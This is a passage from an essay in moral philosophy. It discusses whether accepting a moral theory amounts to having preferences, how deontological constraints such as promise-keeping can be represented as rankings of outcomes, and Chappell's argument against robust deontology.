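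This stops the series, but satisfaction is easy to produce. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to like their lives, might have second-order volitions that succeed in governing what they do. They would surely be satisfied with those volitions. The comparison with arithmetic also helps less than it seems to, because checking a sum again gives us evidence that it is right. If going over one's desires gives evidence that their objects are worth having, then a judgement of worth ends the inquiry. If it shows only that nothing feels wrong, then the conditioned citizens' desires would pass the same check.

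### Values as a separate system

Watson himself holds that valuing and desiring are different sources of motivation, a distinction he traces to Plato's division between reason and appetite. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, leads him to judge what he should do, all things considered. His *motivational system* is the set of considerations that actually moves him. The two overlap but can differ, and when they do, a person may intentionally do something other than what he most values.

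People sometimes desire things they assign no value to. Watson describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good about injuring his opponent, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. Similarly, a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil believes he gives up nothing of value by abstaining, whereas a man who chooses celibacy because he expects it to be more fulfilling can admit that he is giving something up.

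Desires that sound moral can also lie outside the valuational system. Watson's example is a person whose upbringing has left him averse to divorce, although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but his judgement favours it, so inferring his present moral view from his guilt would be a mistake. A moral theory can therefore produce a preference that outlasts the person's acceptance of the theory.

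Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of practical thinking wrong. On Watson's view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their existing desires they would like to act on, and they may decide on something they had not wanted before. The worker thinks that his family needs the money, which gives him a reason to work and also a reason to hope that he will act on his desire to work. On this account he does have a second-order volition, but he has it because he already has a standard.

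It is less clear that Watson explains where values get their authority. He argues that nobody can stand apart from all his values at once, because a person can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. This seems right, but it shows only that an agent needs some standpoint, not that each of his values has authority over his desires. Watson's best description of a person's values is the principles and ends he would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. But a banker might sincerely put forward a life of professional success and still feel, each time he left work early to see his children, that he was at last doing what he cared about. Watson concedes in a 1982 footnote that the worry about indoctrination also applies to his own account.

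### Korsgaard on reflective endorsement

Christine Korsgaard offers a different explanation of authority in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People are conscious of their desires, so they can step back from them and ask whether to act on them. When the worker notices that he wants to stay on the forum, he must still decide whether to treat that desire as a reason. For Korsgaard, a consideration is a reason if it survives this kind of reflection, which is what she means by reflective endorsement.

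Endorsement requires a principle, and Korsgaard's test for principles descends from Kant's test of maxims. She also links principles to a person's "practical identity", a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living. If the worker values himself as a father, failing to support his children conflicts with that identity, so he has an obligation to support them. Korsgaard can accept Watson's premise that adding another desire only adds a competitor, because she takes endorsement to be the agent's judgment about the competing desires. She thinks a reflective agent cannot avoid making this judgment, since even letting the strongest desire win would be a way of deciding what to treat as a reason.

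Korsgaard's account explains why creatures like us cannot escape having some standard, but whether it can show that the standard must be a moral one is much more doubtful. G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed with her lectures, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself for breaking it. He seems to endorse his conduct as firmly as a decent man endorses his. Korsgaard answered that the Mafioso does have an obligation to keep the code, but that fuller reflection would require him to give up the identity behind it, because anyone who values anything must value humanity. Her argument for this last claim is the most disputed part of the book.

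People who act against what they endorse also pose a difficulty. Fritz McDonald argues that Korsgaard's approach does not adequately allow for responsibility for wrong or imprudent acts, and that Kantians should consider borrowing Frankfurt's account of responsibility. The worker would be a suitable test case, since he was responsible for staying on the forum that afternoon even though he would not endorse having done so.

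### What follows if the standard is a preference, or a belief

If accepting a moral theory consists in having preferences about one's own preferences, then the theory determines some preferences. Anyone who accepts that he ought to be working, for example, must prefer having a preference for working over having a preference for relaxing. The argument that a theory only judges preferences would be wrong about these preferences about preferences.

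But this is much less than a believer in strong production wants. The theory would determine the worker's higher-order preference, but not his desire to work, his choice to work, or his overall ranking. That ranking takes into account everything he cares about, including which desires he would like to have, and Watson's objection is a good reason to deny that this wish automatically outweighs the rest.

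We also have reason to doubt that accepting a theory consists in having such a preference. Suppose Ines reads some moral philosophy and becomes convinced that she ought to give away most of her savings. She is horrified, and hopes the argument will never make her want to do it. She seems to accept the conclusion without wanting to want what it requires. We could insist that she does not really accept it, but that would make the connection between acceptance and preference true by definition, as it was when we refused to say that the idle worker accepted his obligation.

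A belief fits Ines's case better. It also allows for the distinction people regularly make between how sure they are that an act is wrong and how wrong they think it would be. Ines might be only 60 per cent sure that keeping the money is wrong, but think it would be very wrong if it is. The strength of a single desire cannot represent both how sure she is and how serious she thinks the wrong would be.

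If the standard is a belief, however, a person needs something more to be moved by it. In the symposium on value, Smith distinguishes recognizing a norm from embracing it, using an etiquette example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man may know that he should use the third person to answer a letter written in the third person, yet not care at all. To act on the norm he must, roughly, want to answer letters as he knows he should. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief brings such a desire with it, but a belief about etiquette plainly need not.

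## Moral theories written as orders of preference

Even if accepting a moral theory is only a matter of belief, it might still be possible to represent the theory as a preference order. Consequentializing a theory means representing it as a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way for act-consequentialists to avoid many of utilitarianism's counterintuitive implications. They take a theory that already avoids those implications, such as a standard form of Kantianism, and look for a ranking that gives the same verdicts. If this always works, one might conclude that anyone who accepts a moral theory has a preference order, including people who think of themselves as following rules.

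### Building a ranking from permissions

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) shows how to get a ranking from knowing only which options a theory permits in every choice an agent could face.

1. Take two outcomes, x and y, and ask what the theory permits when they are the only ones available.
2. If it permits only x, rank x above y. If it permits both, rank them equal.
3. Do the same for every other pair.
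4. Check that the results fit together in one order, without cycles.
5. Check that in larger choices the theory permits exactly those options that rank at least as high as every other option available.

The usual test is a constraint, such as one against breaking promises. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) gives an example in which Abbey has made a promise to Abe, Bertha to Bert, and Carla to Carl, all equally important. Bertha and Carla will break their promises if Abbey keeps hers, and keep them if she breaks hers. The constraint requires Abbey to keep her promise, so step 2 ranks the outcome with two broken promises above the outcome with one.

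This makes sense only if an outcome includes the act itself. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) calls this the "broad" outcome, and calls the act's later effects alone the "narrow" outcome. But adding broken promises to a list of bad things isn't enough, because two would still be worse than one, even if each counted as ten times as bad.

### Whose promise it is, and when

The obvious difference between the promises is that one of them is Abbey's. A single ranking for everyone cannot easily take account of this. Suppose Carla could face the same kind of choice, in which Abbey and Bertha will break their promises unless Carla breaks hers. Suppose also that, other things being equal, fewer broken promises are better. The ranking then has to satisfy all of the following:

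- "Bertha and Carla break theirs" is above "only Abbey breaks hers", because of the constraint on Abbey.
- "Only Abbey breaks hers" is above "Abbey and Bertha break theirs", because fewer is better.
- "Abbey and Bertha break theirs" is above "only Carla breaks hers", because of the constraint on Carla.
- "Only Carla breaks hers" is above "Bertha and Carla break theirs", because fewer is better.

These rankings put the first outcome above itself. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* gives an argument of this form, which it credits to Mark Schroeder, using killings instead of broken promises.

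The usual solution is to give each agent her own ranking. Suppose each person counts her own broken promise as −5 and anyone else's as −1.

| Outcome | Abbey's ranking | Carla's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Only Abbey breaks hers | −5 | −1 |
| Bertha and Carla break theirs | −2 | −6 |
| Only Carla breaks hers | −1 | −5 |
| Abbey and Bertha break theirs | −6 | −2 |

Abbey chooses between the first two outcomes and Carla between the last two. Each does best by her own ranking if she keeps her promise. The weight of 5 is arbitrary, but it determines how strong the constraint is. With this weight, Abbey may break her promise to prevent five others from being broken, and she must break it to prevent six. If the constraint were absolute, Abbey would compare outcomes by her own broken promises first and count other people's only to break ties.

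Dougherty (2013), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral, so that their ranking need not refer to the agent. On the proposal that Portmore attributes to him, everyone should give priority to minimizing the breaking of promises in order to prevent other broken promises. Abbey's promise-breaking would be of that kind, while Bertha's and Carla's would be ordinary. Portmore objects with a case he takes from Lopez and colleagues. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, and he can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to the other two. Intuitively, he should let Mark down. But if he breaks that promise in order to keep the others, he does what the neutral ranking treats as worst. If letting Mark down would instead enable someone else, David, to keep David's own promises to Bill and Frank, it seems that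 Joe should help Mark. A ranking that gives more weight to Joe's own promises gives the intuitive answer in both cases, unlike the neutral ranking.

The cycle also depends on the same outcomes appearing in different people's choices. Brown concedes that if no outcome is available to both Abbey and Carla, a neutral ranking faces no conflict between them. In *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, Nair discusses a proof by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne that consequentialism with a single ranking can accommodate constraints, but Nair thinks they are mistaken.

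Some constraints require the ranking to refer to the time as well. Suppose Joe thinks he must keep the promise due today even if keeping it will lead him to break two others tomorrow. His ranking must give extra weight to whichever promises are due that day, so it changes from one day to the next while his moral theory stays the same. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the anthology *Consequentialism New Directions New Problems* makes the same point about killing now to prevent oneself from killing later. Portmore denies that promises work like this. He thinks a person may break his promise to help a friend move if this stops him from breaking comparable promises on five later occasions.

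### Dreier's case for rewriting theories

Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that the distinction between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. He thinks confusing the two distinctions leads to bad arguments against supposedly non-consequentialist theories. Brown quotes his reason for consequentializing common-sense morality. Its defenders seem committed to saying that we must sometimes do less good than we could, which Dreier says has a "paradoxical air". If their morality has its own ranking of outcomes, they can say, like everybody else, that we should bring about the best one. Abbey's critic may still object to her ranking, but can't accuse her of preferring an outcome that is worse by her own standard.

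Agent-relative rankings make it harder to say what people who accept the same theory have in common. *Agent-Centered Teleology* (van Roojen 2018) reports an answer for egoism that Dreier gave in a later paper. The problem arises for non-cognitivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes such as preferences, not beliefs. Suppose Smith is an egoist, who thinks that each person should promote his own good. His attitude cannot be a preference for states of the world in which Smith does well, because that would make him an *egotist*, who thinks that everyone should promote Smith's good. Dreier's solution is that the egoist prefers having one property himself to having another. He prefers that Smith do well if he is Smith, and that Jones do well if he is Jones.

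The same idea applies to promises. Abbey and Carla would each rather be someone who keeps her promise while two others break theirs than someone who breaks hers while two others keep theirs. They have the same preference between properties, but they rank outcomes differently. Brown compares them to two runners who share the goal of winning a race, though only one of them can win.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* includes the first-person perspective in outcomes. For Abbey, "I break my promise" and "Abbey breaks her promise" are different outcomes, even though they describe the same event. The paper supports this with the example of a rich prizewinner who mistakes her own reflection for a woman in the next queue and judges it better that this woman get the only prize left. Only Abbey can face the outcome "I, Abbey, break my promise", so a single neutral ranking can put it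 at the bottom without affecting Carla's choices. This removes the cycle, but, as the paper acknowledges, showing that such a ranking is possible doesn't justify it.

Brown objects to rankings of outcomes paired with people. If one such ranking matches a theory, so do many others, because nobody ever has to choose between being Abbey and being Carla. We could reverse the order of "being Abbey, who breaks her promise" and "being Carla, who breaks hers" without changing what either of them may do. Brown concludes that no single thing is *the* good that everyone ought to maximize. This is a problem for someone who wants to call the theory consequentialist, but it matters less if we only want to know what Abbey prefers, since she need not rank being Abbey against being Carla.

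### Theories that resist ranking

Brown defines consequentialism strictly, as the view that what is right always maximizes exactly one complete ranking, which is the same for everyone. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* What the theory permits in a given choice does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* Every choice includes at least one option that the theory permits.
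- *Dominance.* If the theory permits x and forbids y in one choice, it never permits y in any other choice where x is available.

The last two conditions together rule out cycles. Suppose a theory permits only x when the choice is between x and y, only y when it is between y and z, and only z when it is between z and x. By dominance, each option is wrong whenever the option permitted over it is available, so if all three are available, all three are wrong, which is a moral dilemma.

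Giving each agent a separate ranking avoids the first condition, but theories can also violate the other two. Suppose a theory says that breaking a promise is always wrong, and a man has promised to attend two weddings at the same hour. Everything he can do is wrong, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top.

A ranking with gaps, in which some options are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other, could represent the theory only if the best option had to be at least as good as all the others. Brown argues that an option counts as one of the best if nothing is better than it. Suppose he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, unsurpassed by any other, and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. She has no grounds for complaint if Stonehenge turns out to be neither more impressive, less impressive nor equally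 impressive. On this understanding of "best", the man may attend either wedding, so the ranking does not represent the theory that condemned him whichever he chose.

Acts beyond duty cause trouble because a ranking treats all permissible options as equally good. If a woman may either keep a kidney or donate it to a stranger, the two options must tie for first place, even if she thinks donating is better. Brown discusses a theory from Ted Sider that allows people to sacrifice their own good. On this theory, an act is right if it maximizes either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent.

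| Option | Agent's well-being | Other person's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

When all three are available, she may choose A, which gives the highest total, or B, since no option is better for the other person, but she may not choose C. B and C have the same total, so if A is unavailable, C becomes permissible even though B is still available, which violates dominance. Portmore uses two rankings to handle acts beyond duty, but leaves this refinement aside in *Consequentializing Constraints*.

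Nair points out that acts beyond duty are usually thought to conflict with consequentialism less deeply than constraints do. Acts beyond duty are incompatible with the claim that a right act never has a worse outcome than an alternative, but compatible with the claim that doing what is best is always right. Constraints, as philosophers traditionally understand them, are incompatible with both claims.

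Sider's theory is also sensitive to the menu, the set of available options. So is satisficing, which permits anything good enough. On one version, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would. If three options produce 120, 100 and 80 units of well-being, the third is wrong because it falls below 96, which is 80 per cent of 120. If an option that produces 60 replaces the one that produces 120, the threshold drops to 80 and the option that produces 80 becomes right, although the one that produces 100 is still available.

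If each menu can have its own ranking, any theory that always permits something can be written as a set of rankings, by placing the options it permits on each menu at the top of that menu's ranking. We would therefore learn nothing about the theory from the existence of such rankings.

### Dietrich and List's alternative

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by its account of reasons, which specifies what properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. Roughly, the theory permits an option if the option's relevant properties together weigh at least as heavily as those of every alternative. The theory ranks bundles of properties rather than whole outcomes.

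The properties can include an option's relations to the other options. Wolfgang Schwarz, who discusses their model, notes that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. It may be polite to take one from a full plate but rude to take the last. The satisficer's standard, "at least 80 per cent as good as the best available", also compares an option with the others. The model can therefore represent what changes from one menu to the next, whereas a separate ranking for each menu would show only that something changed.

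It can also distinguish theories that permit exactly the same acts. Dietrich and List call the possibility of such theories the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". Suppose Abbey thinks that breaking a promise is wrong because it wrongs the person she promised, while Carla thinks it is wrong because God forbids it. If God forbids exactly the acts that Abbey thinks are wrong, the same ranking by verdicts fits both views. But if Carla loses her faith, she may stop thinking that she has to keep her promises, and we could not have predicted this from the ranking.

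### Portmore: ranking by what the agent ought to prefer

Brown asks only whether a ranking and a theory agree about which acts are right. Portmore also wants the ranking to explain the theory's verdicts. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a prospect that the agent ought to prefer, and this is what most fundamentally makes it permissible. An act's prospect is the set of ways the world might go if the agent performed it, with a probability for each.

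What an agent has reason to prefer can differ from what is impersonally best. Portmore thinks he should prefer his daughter's rescue to a stranger's, even if the stranger's rescue would be slightly better impersonally. Similarly, Abbey should give her own promises more weight than other people's, but she should also care about preventing injury, murder and broken promises generally. She therefore has to keep her promise to Abe, though she could break a promise to help a friend move if breaking it would save someone's limb or prevent a million comparable broken promises.

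Portmore rejects the alternative, Robert Nozick's side-constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever end they would serve. A side-constraint theorist can reach the same verdicts by writing exceptions into the constraints, but Portmore replies that the theorist needs the ends anyway. Someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, and Portmore thinks this is because keeping promises was one of the things she ought to want. If people ought to have these ends and pursue them, a further constraint adds nothing.

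Portmore also thinks his theory does better when it is indeterminate whether somebody made a promise. Suppose Lupe said at a party that she promised to vote for a certain candidate, but there is no fact about whether she was too drunk to make a real promise. A ban on breaking promises does not settle whether she may vote for someone else. Portmore can say that she should want to have broken no promise, and that this end has a certain weight against the good of electing a better candidate.

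On this account, a moral theory does prescribe preferences, and it prescribes them before it prescribes acts.

### Objections to putting the ranking first

Hurley (2018), in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, criticizes the assumption that every reason for action is a reason to bring about some outcome. I can bring it about that Sue goes to a meeting by paying her or calling in a favour. If my reasons for my own acts work the same way, my reason to keep a promise is a reason to *bring it about* that I keep it, which I might do by hiring a hypnotist. This seems to treat my own conduct as if it were somebody else's. Also, bringing something about is sometimes only a way of keeping a promise, as when I have a tree planted in your name because I said I would.

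Portmore answers that an agent's aim need not be an effect of the act. A person can run with no aim except to run. Hurley thinks this misses the difference between aiming to bring it about that I run and just running. His objection is serious for Portmore, who claims that the ranking explains what we ought to do, but it doesn't affect Brown's weaker claim that a ranking can match a theory's verdicts.

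In "Consequentialists Must Kill" (2021), which Portmore quotes, Christopher Howard objects to the consequentializer's account of where the constraint comes from. He argues that our reasons not to infringe on people's wills come from the value of those particular people, and so not from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. He also calls the consequentializer's explanation "self-indulgent", because it seems to rest on a wish not to be the one who does wrong. Applied to promises, the objection would be that Abbey should keep her promise for Abe's sake, not for the sake of her own record.

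Portmore replies that a reason can come from a preference that is itself based on the value of people. He argues that because people matter, we must respect them, so we ought to adopt the end of not treating them as mere means and therefore prefer prospects in which we don't. To answer the charge of self-indulgence, he imagines that you have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, either of which would kill him, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. You have just enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. If you cared most about clean hands, you would save Valentino to avoid being a murderer. Portmore's theory can imply that you should save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and cannot undo it.

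This answers the charge of self-indulgence fairly well. The reply about sources is weaker, because Portmore begins his explanation with a duty of respect and brings in preferences only later. Howard could accept the duty and say that it forbids the act directly, without a preference in between. Portmore admits that on his view there is no straightforward answer to whether the right comes before the good.

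Muñoz thinks that consequentializers undermine their own reason for being consequentialists. His argument has two premises:

1. The idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome is compelling only if to act is just to produce an outcome.
2. If killing is worse than letting die, acting is not just producing an outcome.

Consequentializers who want to match common sense say that killing is worse in itself, but this gives up what made their view attractive. On Muñoz's alternative, some acts respond to facts that are already settled. For example, Abbey's reason to keep her promise is that she made it, and that reason doesn't depend on any result she hopes for.

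A consequentializer can challenge the second premise by saying that an act produces itself as part of its broad outcome, so that killing and letting die produce different things. Muñoz is aware of this broad sense of "produce", but he objects that it helps only if the act is bad in itself, for no further reason. He thinks someone who holds that only outcomes give acts their point is not entitled to say that. Portmore only notes that Hurley and Muñoz disagree with him and says that his view of choice-worthy action is "quite difficult to deny".

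People can also consequentialize for other reasons, such as to use the tools of decision theory. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder distinguishes three arguments for consequentializing, two of them incompatible with each other, and concludes that none significantly threatens a committed non-consequentialist.

### Constraints under uncertainty

When agents don't know what their acts will lead to, decision theory needs more than an order of outcomes. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, so the sizes of the values matter. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, argues that this is a problem for anyone who represents a constraint by giving violations a huge negative value.

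Suppose you must not violate a certain constraint even to save a million lives. The disvalue of a violation then has to be greater than that of a million deaths. Now suppose you can save ten thousand people by an act that has a 1 per cent chance of violating the constraint. One per cent of the disvalue of a violation is greater than the disvalue of ten thousand deaths, so you must let the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. The result would be worse still if the disvalue were infinite, because any chance of a violation, however small, would outweigh any number of lives.

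The badness of deaths might not grow in proportion to their number, so Pruss offers a second case. A bomb has a 1 per cent chance of working, and will kill a million people if it does. You can disarm it only by doing something that has an independent 1 per cent chance of violating the constraint. The probabilities are equal, so if a violation is worse than a million deaths, the risk of a violation is worse than the risk from the bomb. Yet it seems right to disarm the bomb. Pruss suggests that knowingly violating a constraint means setting one's will against a basic good, and that someone who takes a small risk of violating it is not doing this.

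The first case is much less worrying for moderate constraints. If it takes a thousand lives to justify a violation, it takes only ten to justify a 1 per cent risk of a violation. The second case is harder to avoid, because a violation still outweighs any number of deaths below the threshold when the two are equally probable. A consequentializer could rank risky prospects directly and treat a knowing violation as worse than a hundred separate 1 per cent risks. This would fit Pruss's judgement, but it would mean giving up the standard way of calculating with probabilities, a large part of the reason for using decision theory.

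### From the theory's ranking to the agent's

Even if some ranking matches everything Abbey's theory implies about right and wrong, she may not have that ranking herself. She may accept the theory and still break her promise, just as the idle worker accepts his obligation and still relaxes.

If she always complies, she has the ranking in the choice sense, at least for the choices she faces. But her choices may fit more than one ranking. If she never has to weigh her promise against more than two of other people's, a weight of 3 on her own promises predicts the same conduct as a weight of 50. We also don't know how she decides. She might ask whether she promised and whether anything terrible will happen if she keeps her word, without comparing outcomes.

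Brown raises a similar worry about theories. A consequentialist theory that copies another theory's verdicts may still be a different theory, since the original may not include the copy's claims about which outcomes are good. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds a blue replica of it, you still have a red house. Brown lets the consequentializer avoid this worry by stipulating that "the good" means whatever ought to be maximized. We could also stipulate that "Abbey's preferences" means whatever ranking matches her moral verdicts. But the phrase would then be only another name for her moral views, and we wouldn't learn anything about what she wants.

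Her hopes could differ from her verdicts even if she never did anything wrong. Suppose she wakes up in hospital with no memory of last week. She learns that either she broke her promise to Abe while Bertha and Carla kept theirs, or she kept hers while they broke theirs. She can no longer choose between these outcomes, but she might hope that she kept her promise, as her ranking would suggest. Or she might hope that only one person was let down, while still believing that it would have been wrong of her to break her promise.

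## Whether a ban on an act is also a reason to prefer that it not be done

If Abbey, in hospital, ought to hope that she kept her promise, the constraint against breaking promises applies to her preferences as well as her acts. The constraint applies only to her acts if she may instead hope that only one person had to put up with a broken promise.

Philosophers usually discuss this with examples of killing instead of promises. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case with the same structure as Abbey's, in which one violation would prevent two others. The puzzle is that the rule seems to rest on how bad such violations are, yet it forbids the one act that would reduce their number. Bruns (2021) distinguishes readings of the puzzle about concern, goals, preference and value, and only the one about preference matters here.

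The most discussed case comes from Kieran Setiya. Richard Yetter Chappell, who rejects constraints, develops it in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five murderers are each about to kill a different victim. A man called Protagonist can stop all five, but only by killing a sixth person himself. The result is *Five Killings* if he does nothing and *One Killing to Prevent Five* if he kills.

Suppose it would be wrong for Protagonist to kill. What should he prefer, and what should a bystander with no connection to anyone involved prefer? "Prefer" here means to rank the two ways the world could go overall, including the acts in them. Protagonist may long to save the five, but that doesn't settle how he ranks the outcomes. *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021), another of Chappell's blog posts, compares this longing to a dieter's craving for chocolate cake. The dieter can feel the craving and still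 think it better overall to keep to the diet.

### Setiya's principle, and the bystander

In *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), Setiya defines consequentialism by two claims, which Chappell quotes in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017). Under the first, the "Action-Preference Nexus", you should do one of the available acts whose consequences you should prefer to those of all the others. Under the second, "Agent-Neutrality", which consequences you should prefer does not depend on descriptions that refer back to you.

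Protagonist has only two options. If he should do nothing, the nexus implies that he should prefer Five Killings. Agent-neutrality then implies that everyone else should prefer it too. So on Setiya's definition a consequentialist can refuse to kill, provided that people ought to have different preferences from a utilitarian's. Chappell thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak, but we can assess the nexus and agent-neutrality without deciding whether to call their combination consequentialism.

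Setiya supports neutrality with an observation about bystanders, which *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) quotes with approval. He says that, in general, if you should not harm one person in a way that would benefit others, you should not want other people to do it either. Suppose you see on a security camera that a surgeon is about to kill a sleeping patient whose organs would save five others. Most people who think the surgeon must not do this would also hope that he doesn't, and it would be strange to condemn the killing while hoping that he goes through with it.

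Dougherty uses a smaller case, in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. His agent-neutral version of the constraint becomes Setiya's view if we add that everyone should prefer that nobody kill for such a purpose. Such a constraint seems to be about the potential victim. If a person's dignity rules out using her as a means, it is hard to see why only the person who would kill her should respect it.

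Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints. One difficulty arises when somebody will violate a constraint whatever happens. Suppose that either you or a stranger will kill one person to prevent five killings. The number of deaths is the same either way, but many people would hope that the stranger does it. If they are right, the preference that goes with the constraint is partly agent-relative. Portmore makes the same point about broken promises, and notes that even Setiya suggests that each of us ought to prefer, other things being equal, that someone else break a promise rather than that we do.

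Someone could reply that we have a neutral reason to want nobody to kill in this way and a separate reason to want not to do it ourselves. In a note to *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, Cox and Hammerton say that in one of their cases the agent's neutral reason derives from her agent-relative one. If that is true in general, Setiya has the order of explanation backwards.

The objection does not show that bystanders should be indifferent to what Protagonist does. Cox and Hammerton themselves find it "highly plausible", in the cases they and Setiya discuss, that what an agent must do matches what others should morally prefer her to do. They mention a possible exception for some acts that go beyond duty. A person could consistently prefer Five Killings to a stranger's killing one to prevent five, and prefer both to killing one to prevent five herself. This ranking is agent-relative,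 but she would still want the stranger to obey the constraint.

### Robust and quiet deontology

Chappell's *Preference and Prevention: A New Paradox of Deontology* (*Free & Equal*, first issue) names the two main positions on what bystanders should prefer. According to *robust* deontology, we should generally prefer that an agent do something permissible rather than something seriously wrong, though there may be exceptions for people with a strong personal interest, such as the father of one of the five. According to *quiet* deontology, constraints give reasons only to the agent, and everyone else should hope, as a utilitarian would, that Protagonist brings about the better outcome.

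Quiet deontologists can disagree about what Protagonist himself should prefer, which gives three positions:

| View | Protagonist should prefer | A bystander should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Five Killings | Five Killings |
| Quiet towards bystanders | Five Killings | One Killing to Prevent Five |
| Quiet towards everyone | One Killing to Prevent Five | One Killing to Prevent Five |

A deontologist who is quiet only towards bystanders can accept Setiya's nexus but must reject agent-neutrality. Abbey's ranking fits this view because it gives extra weight to her own broken promises. A deontologist who is quiet towards everyone must reject the nexus, because she thinks Protagonist should prefer the outcome in which he kills, yet should do nothing.

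Chappell thinks deontologists have good reasons to want the robust view. It protects them from the charge that they care mainly about keeping their own hands clean, because they would want everyone to obey the constraint. It also fits the thought that moral perfection is nothing to regret. On the quiet view, an ideal spectator, or God, would sometimes wish that a fully informed person hadn't done exactly what morality required of her.

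### The argument against robust deontology

Chappell published a first version of his argument in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020). It starts with the observation that preferring five killings to one is odd. A deontologist can explain the preference by saying that killing someone as a means is a special kind of killing. In later versions, Chappell accepts this explanation and looks for the problem in two further outcomes.

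| Outcome | What Protagonist does | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | The five |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills the sixth person to save the five, and succeeds | The sixth person |
| Failed Prevention | Kills the sixth person to save the five, but fails | All six |
| Six Killings | Kills the sixth person for fun | All six |

Chappell calls one outcome *vastly preferable* to another if the preference for it should be stronger than the preference that one ordinary murder not happen. The rankings in the argument are those of an ideal observer with no personal stake. In the published paper, the argument is essentially this:

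1. Protagonist acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five, because he violates an important constraint, and he ought to bring about Five Killings instead.
2. If an agent can bring about only one of two outcomes, and bringing about the first would be wrong because it violates an important constraint, while bringing about the second would not be wrong, then an observer may prefer the second.
3. So an observer may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
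4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
5. Failed Prevention is at least as preferable as Six Killings.
6. So an observer may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
7. But no observer may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings, because the difference between them is one ordinary murder.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. The argument is meant to refute premise 1, but someone who wants to keep that premise can reject another one instead.

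To illustrate the problem with numbers, let one ordinary murder count as −1, so that Five Killings is at −5 and Six Killings at −6. By step 3, One Killing to Prevent Five may be below −5. By premise 5, Failed Prevention is no lower than −6. The gap between them is therefore less than 1, even though Failed Prevention involves five more murders. The argument assumes only that five murders are worse than one, not that they are exactly five times as bad.

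Premise 2 is weaker than it might look. The 2021 draft said that observers *should* prefer the permissible option, but the published version requires only that they may prefer it. The premise compares the options in one agent's choice and does not require anyone to minimize the number of wrong acts in the world.

Chappell defends premise 4 by considering the moment after Protagonist has killed. We may wish he hadn't, but the sixth person is dead, and the only open question is whether five more people die. Their deaths would benefit nobody. Someone who didn't much mind whether the rescue worked would seem to have no respect for the five. One reader of the 2021 draft objected that Protagonist acts equally wrongly whether he succeeds or fails. Chappell agreed that this could be so but replied that the premise ranks worlds, which can be very unequal even when the acts that lead to them are equally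 wrong.

Premise 5 compares two outcomes in which the same six people die. Motives may not affect how we should rank such outcomes. If they do, Chappell says, wanting to save lives can't be worse than wanting to kill for fun.

### What a robust deontologist can reject

Setiya noticed part of the problem, which is that anyone with his view must prefer even two ordinary murders to One Killing to Prevent Five. He defends this preference by considering how the events unfold. If someone will die unless a rescuer wrongly kills an innocent person, then "the damage has been done", and their situation is as bad as if they were going to be killed. So, he argues, One Killing to Prevent Five starts out as badly as Five Killings and then gets worse, because an innocent stranger dies.

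Chappell replies that if the damage is already done, the rescue achieves little, and so Setiya must deny premise 4. This reply is fair, but Setiya might be able to restrict his claim by saying that the threat to the five is as bad as their deaths only while averting it would require a wrong. Once Protagonist has killed, saving them requires no further wrong, so it matters a great deal whether he succeeds. That seems natural for someone watching events as they happen, but it does not settle how an observer should rank the complete outcomes. If she ranks One Killing to Prevent Five below Five Killings and also accepts premises 4 and 5, she still faces the contradiction.

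Rejecting premise 5 is possible but unattractive. Suppose a robust deontologist counts killing someone as a means to saving others as −6. One Killing to Prevent Five then scores −6 and Failed Prevention −11, which leaves a suitably large gap between them. But Six Killings still scores −6, so she must strongly prefer that Protagonist kill for fun rather than in a failed attempt to help, which hardly anyone would hope for.

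She might instead question the sizes of the preferences. The ranking of the four outcomes contains no cycle, and the contradiction appears only because Chappell assumes that the gap between the first and last outcomes is bigger than any gap between adjacent ones. Perhaps the preference for Five Killings expresses respect for the sixth person and has no size on a scale of lives. Pruss's cases about risk already gave deontologists some reason to doubt that constraints fit such a scale.

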